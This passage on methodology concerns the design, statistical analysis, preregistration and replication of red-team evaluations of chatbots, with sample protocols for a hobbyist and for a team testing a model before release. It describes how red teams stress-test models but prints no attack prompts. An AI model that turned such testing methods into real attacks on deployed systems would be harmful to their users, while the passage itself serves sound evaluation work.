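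*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, develops multilevel models for analysing AI evaluations. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The multilevel estimate of overall performance was midway between the two subjects' scores, with a wider range of uncertainty. Similarly, if one tester holds most of a red team's conversations, a plain average mostly reflects that tester's results.

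Their worked examples had no human testers, but adding a term for testers is straightforward, and Footman's analysis includes one for interviewers. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of Google's Gemini as a tutor, also used multilevel regression because each person playing a learner had talked to each system several times.

The prompt term deals with a mistake in psychology research that Clark (1973) identified in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Suppose that an experiment compares how quickly people read twenty nouns and twenty verbs. A standard test may show that new readers would produce the same difference with those forty words, but not that nouns and verbs differ in general, because the chosen nouns might just be easy ones. Clark described this as treating the words as fixed when they are a sample. Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*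 and found that in extreme cases standard tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

Red-team prompts are a sample too, and sending the same ones many more times may add very little information. Luettgau and colleagues gave agents about ten attempts at each task in a benchmark, and on most tasks the agents either passed every attempt or failed every attempt.

A multilevel model can't remove the effect of an expectation that all testers share. If every tester expects failures, the effect becomes part of *c*ₖ and looks like a property of the language model. An analyst can add a term for each tester's stated expectation, but this helps only if those expectations vary. With just five testers, the data also provide little information about how much testers differ in general, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

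Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two language models as equivalent if the uncertainty range for one lies entirely within the range for the other. This is risky for a small exercise, because a lack of data can make a range wide.

### Four kinds of replication

People who say that a red-team result has "replicated" may mean quite different things.

| Replication | What stays the same | What it can reveal |
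|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same prompts | Every word the tester wrote | A lucky result, or a change in the model |
| Rewording the prompts | The subject and the request | A result that depends on particular wording |
| Using a new tester with the same brief | The instructions and scoring rule | The influence of the original tester |
| Using a new team with its own design | Only the question | The influence of the original brief, scenario or scoring rule |

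Rerunning the prompts cannot expose an expectancy effect, because they still contain all of the tester's cues. It is still a sensible first step, because a finding may not hold even in situations very similar to the one tested. *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, a post on a statistics blog, raises this objection to the cautious rule that findings hold only in such situations.

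Rewording a prompt can show that a cue affects the model's response, but not that the tester's expectation introduced it. The opening message is a good place to start, because *ADVERSA* (2026), an evaluation of models under sustained pressure, suggests that the framing of the first turn mattered more than repeated pressure in later turns.

A new tester can expose the original tester's personal expectation if the two expect different things. But a brief that describes the model as easy to break will influence both of them. A new team can expose an expectation built into the brief or the scenario, but not one that both teams hold. Because a new team changes so much at once, the reason for a different result is often unclear. The teams can narrow down the possible reasons by exchanging one element at a time, for instance by giving one team's testers the other team's brief. To show that expectation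 was the cause, they would still have to randomly assign expectations to testers.

### Registering the plan and publishing every attempt

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting the data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on language models need it because researchers can easily try many versions. She simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

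Researchers using Vaccaro's template specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the limit on retries, and how they will score replies and handle refusals. Those planning to test several wordings or models must list them all beforehand and report every result. Plans can include decisions that depend on early results if the rules for making them are written down in advance.

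John Horton and colleagues have questioned the point of preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to keep trying until something works. A researcher could still do all the searching first and then register the version that worked. The template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher has already tried, although nobody can force an honest answer.

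Preregistration lets readers see the wording Ana chose before she had any replies. If she follows her plan, it also stops her from adding leading questions when the early results disappoint her. It doesn't prevent an expectancy effect, since she could register forty leading questions. Kekecs and colleagues addressed the risk that researchers depart from their plan by sending each result straight to a public repository that kept every version of the data.

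Red teams should likewise publish every attempt, including the failed ones, because a success rate can't be interpreted without them. Some of the prompts may be dangerous to release. *ADVERSA* released its evaluation software but withheld the attack prompts, while Feffer and colleagues planned to share sensitive material on request with researchers and with safety teams at the affected developers. A red team can also publish a table with a row for each attempt, giving the tester's code number, the subject, the model version and the score. Readers could then check the counts and the differences between testers, but checking the scoring would require a trusted outsider to read a random sample of the transcripts.

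### Models that change or disappear

A developer can change a model without changing its name, or withdraw it before anyone has repeated a test. A replicator can then rescore the old transcripts but can't find out what another tester would have got from the original model. Vaccaro recommends recording the version and date of access, keeping complete logs, and, for models with downloadable weights, recording a digital fingerprint of the exact file.

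A red team can also test an open-weight model alongside the developer's model as a reference, and save a copy of it. If testers a year later find twice as many failures in both models, the testers or the method have probably changed. If they find more failures only in the developer's model, a change in that model is the more likely explanation. New testers can replicate the results only while the model is still available, which may be a matter of days for a pre-release version.

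### A protocol for an afternoon

A hobbyist can separate exploration from measurement in just under four hours. The example below tests whether a chatbot gives unsafe advice about stopping common medicines. The hobbyist should first check that the provider's terms allow such testing. The times are rough estimates.

| Step | Time | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record the model, the date and the failure rate you expect | 10 minutes | None |
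| Explore freely and save every conversation | 50 minutes | None with a free account |
| Write ten new questions, each in a neutral version and two that lean in opposite directions, and write a scoring rule. Save them in a time-stamped file | 40 minutes | None |
| Send each of the 30 messages twice, in random order, using a new chat each time with memory switched off | 60 minutes | None by hand, or pennies per reply through a paid connection |
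| Shuffle the 60 replies and have a friend score them, seeing only the neutral version of each question | 50 minutes | 40 minutes of the friend's time |
| Write up all the results, including the prediction | 20 minutes | None |

If the hobbyist gets a dangerous reply while exploring, they can report it as evidence that the model can give one. It doesn't count towards the failure rate, which is calculated only from the new questions.

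Sixty replies are enough to detect a large effect of wording but too few to detect a rare failure. If none of the 20 neutral replies is a failure, the true failure rate for such questions could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If the two replies to each question always match, there are effectively only ten observations, and the upper limit rises to 26%. One person also wrote all the questions, so it would help if a friend with the opposite expectation wrote half of them.

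### A protocol for a team before a release

A professional team can follow the same order with more people. In this example, a developer wants to know whether a new chatbot is safer than the one it will replace.

| Stage | Work | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Two people spend two days deciding what the test must establish | 32 |
| Open exploration | Six experienced testers attack the new model for a week | 240 |
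| Design | Two people write and register 100 new openings, a scoring rule and an analysis plan | 40 |
| Measurement | Fifty new testers each have an hour's briefing and hold twenty ten-minute conversations | 217 |
| Scoring | Two blinded scorers spend five minutes on each conversation, and a third reads the tenth on which they disagree | 175 |
| Analysis | One person spends three days fitting and checking the multilevel model | 24 |
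| Outside replication | Two people from another organisation spend a week on a test of their own design | 80 |
| Report and archive | One person spends two days on them | 16 |

The total is 824 person-hours, or about $82,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, provides a structure for the first stage, starting with the project's purpose, success criteria and available resources.

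During exploration, testers should use any method they like and follow their suspicions. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* stresses that evaluators will underestimate a model unless they draw out the full range of what it can do. The team gives reproducible failures to the developer straight away and uses its other findings to choose subjects for the measurement stage. It then finishes any changes to the model and freezes the version before measuring anything.

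In the measurement stage, each tester holds ten conversations with each chatbot without knowing which is which, so a tester's generally harsh or gentle manner affects both. Ten different testers use each opening, which lets the analyst separate the effects of testers from those of openings. Beforehand, a random half of the testers read true accounts of failures, and the others read true accounts of attacks that the chatbots resisted. All testers predict a failure rate before they start. With an overall failure rate of 20% and *ρ* at 0.05, this design has about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of the briefing, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

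A language model could do most of the scoring more cheaply, but *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on an LLM judge's raw scores. It describes corrections that use a smaller set of human scores, so the team would still need people to score a random sample. For the analysis, the team could use *HiBayES*, which fits multilevel models to logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation program.

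If the budget is too small, the team should reduce the number of conversations per tester before reducing the number of testers. Fifty testers with ten conversations each give an effective sample size of about 345, while twenty-five testers with twenty each give about 256.

Tests of agents can cost far more. Luettgau and colleagues noted in 2025 that a single agent task could use hundreds of dollars' worth of computing. At $200 a run, 1,000 runs would cost $200,000, so a team might have to do fewer runs and spread them over as many tasks as possible.

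If the developer changes the chatbot after the measurement, the team can send the 100 openings to the new version and have the same scorers compare its first replies with the old ones, which would take a day or two. If the replies have clearly changed, the measured rate no longer applies and the team needs to repeat the measurement with testers.
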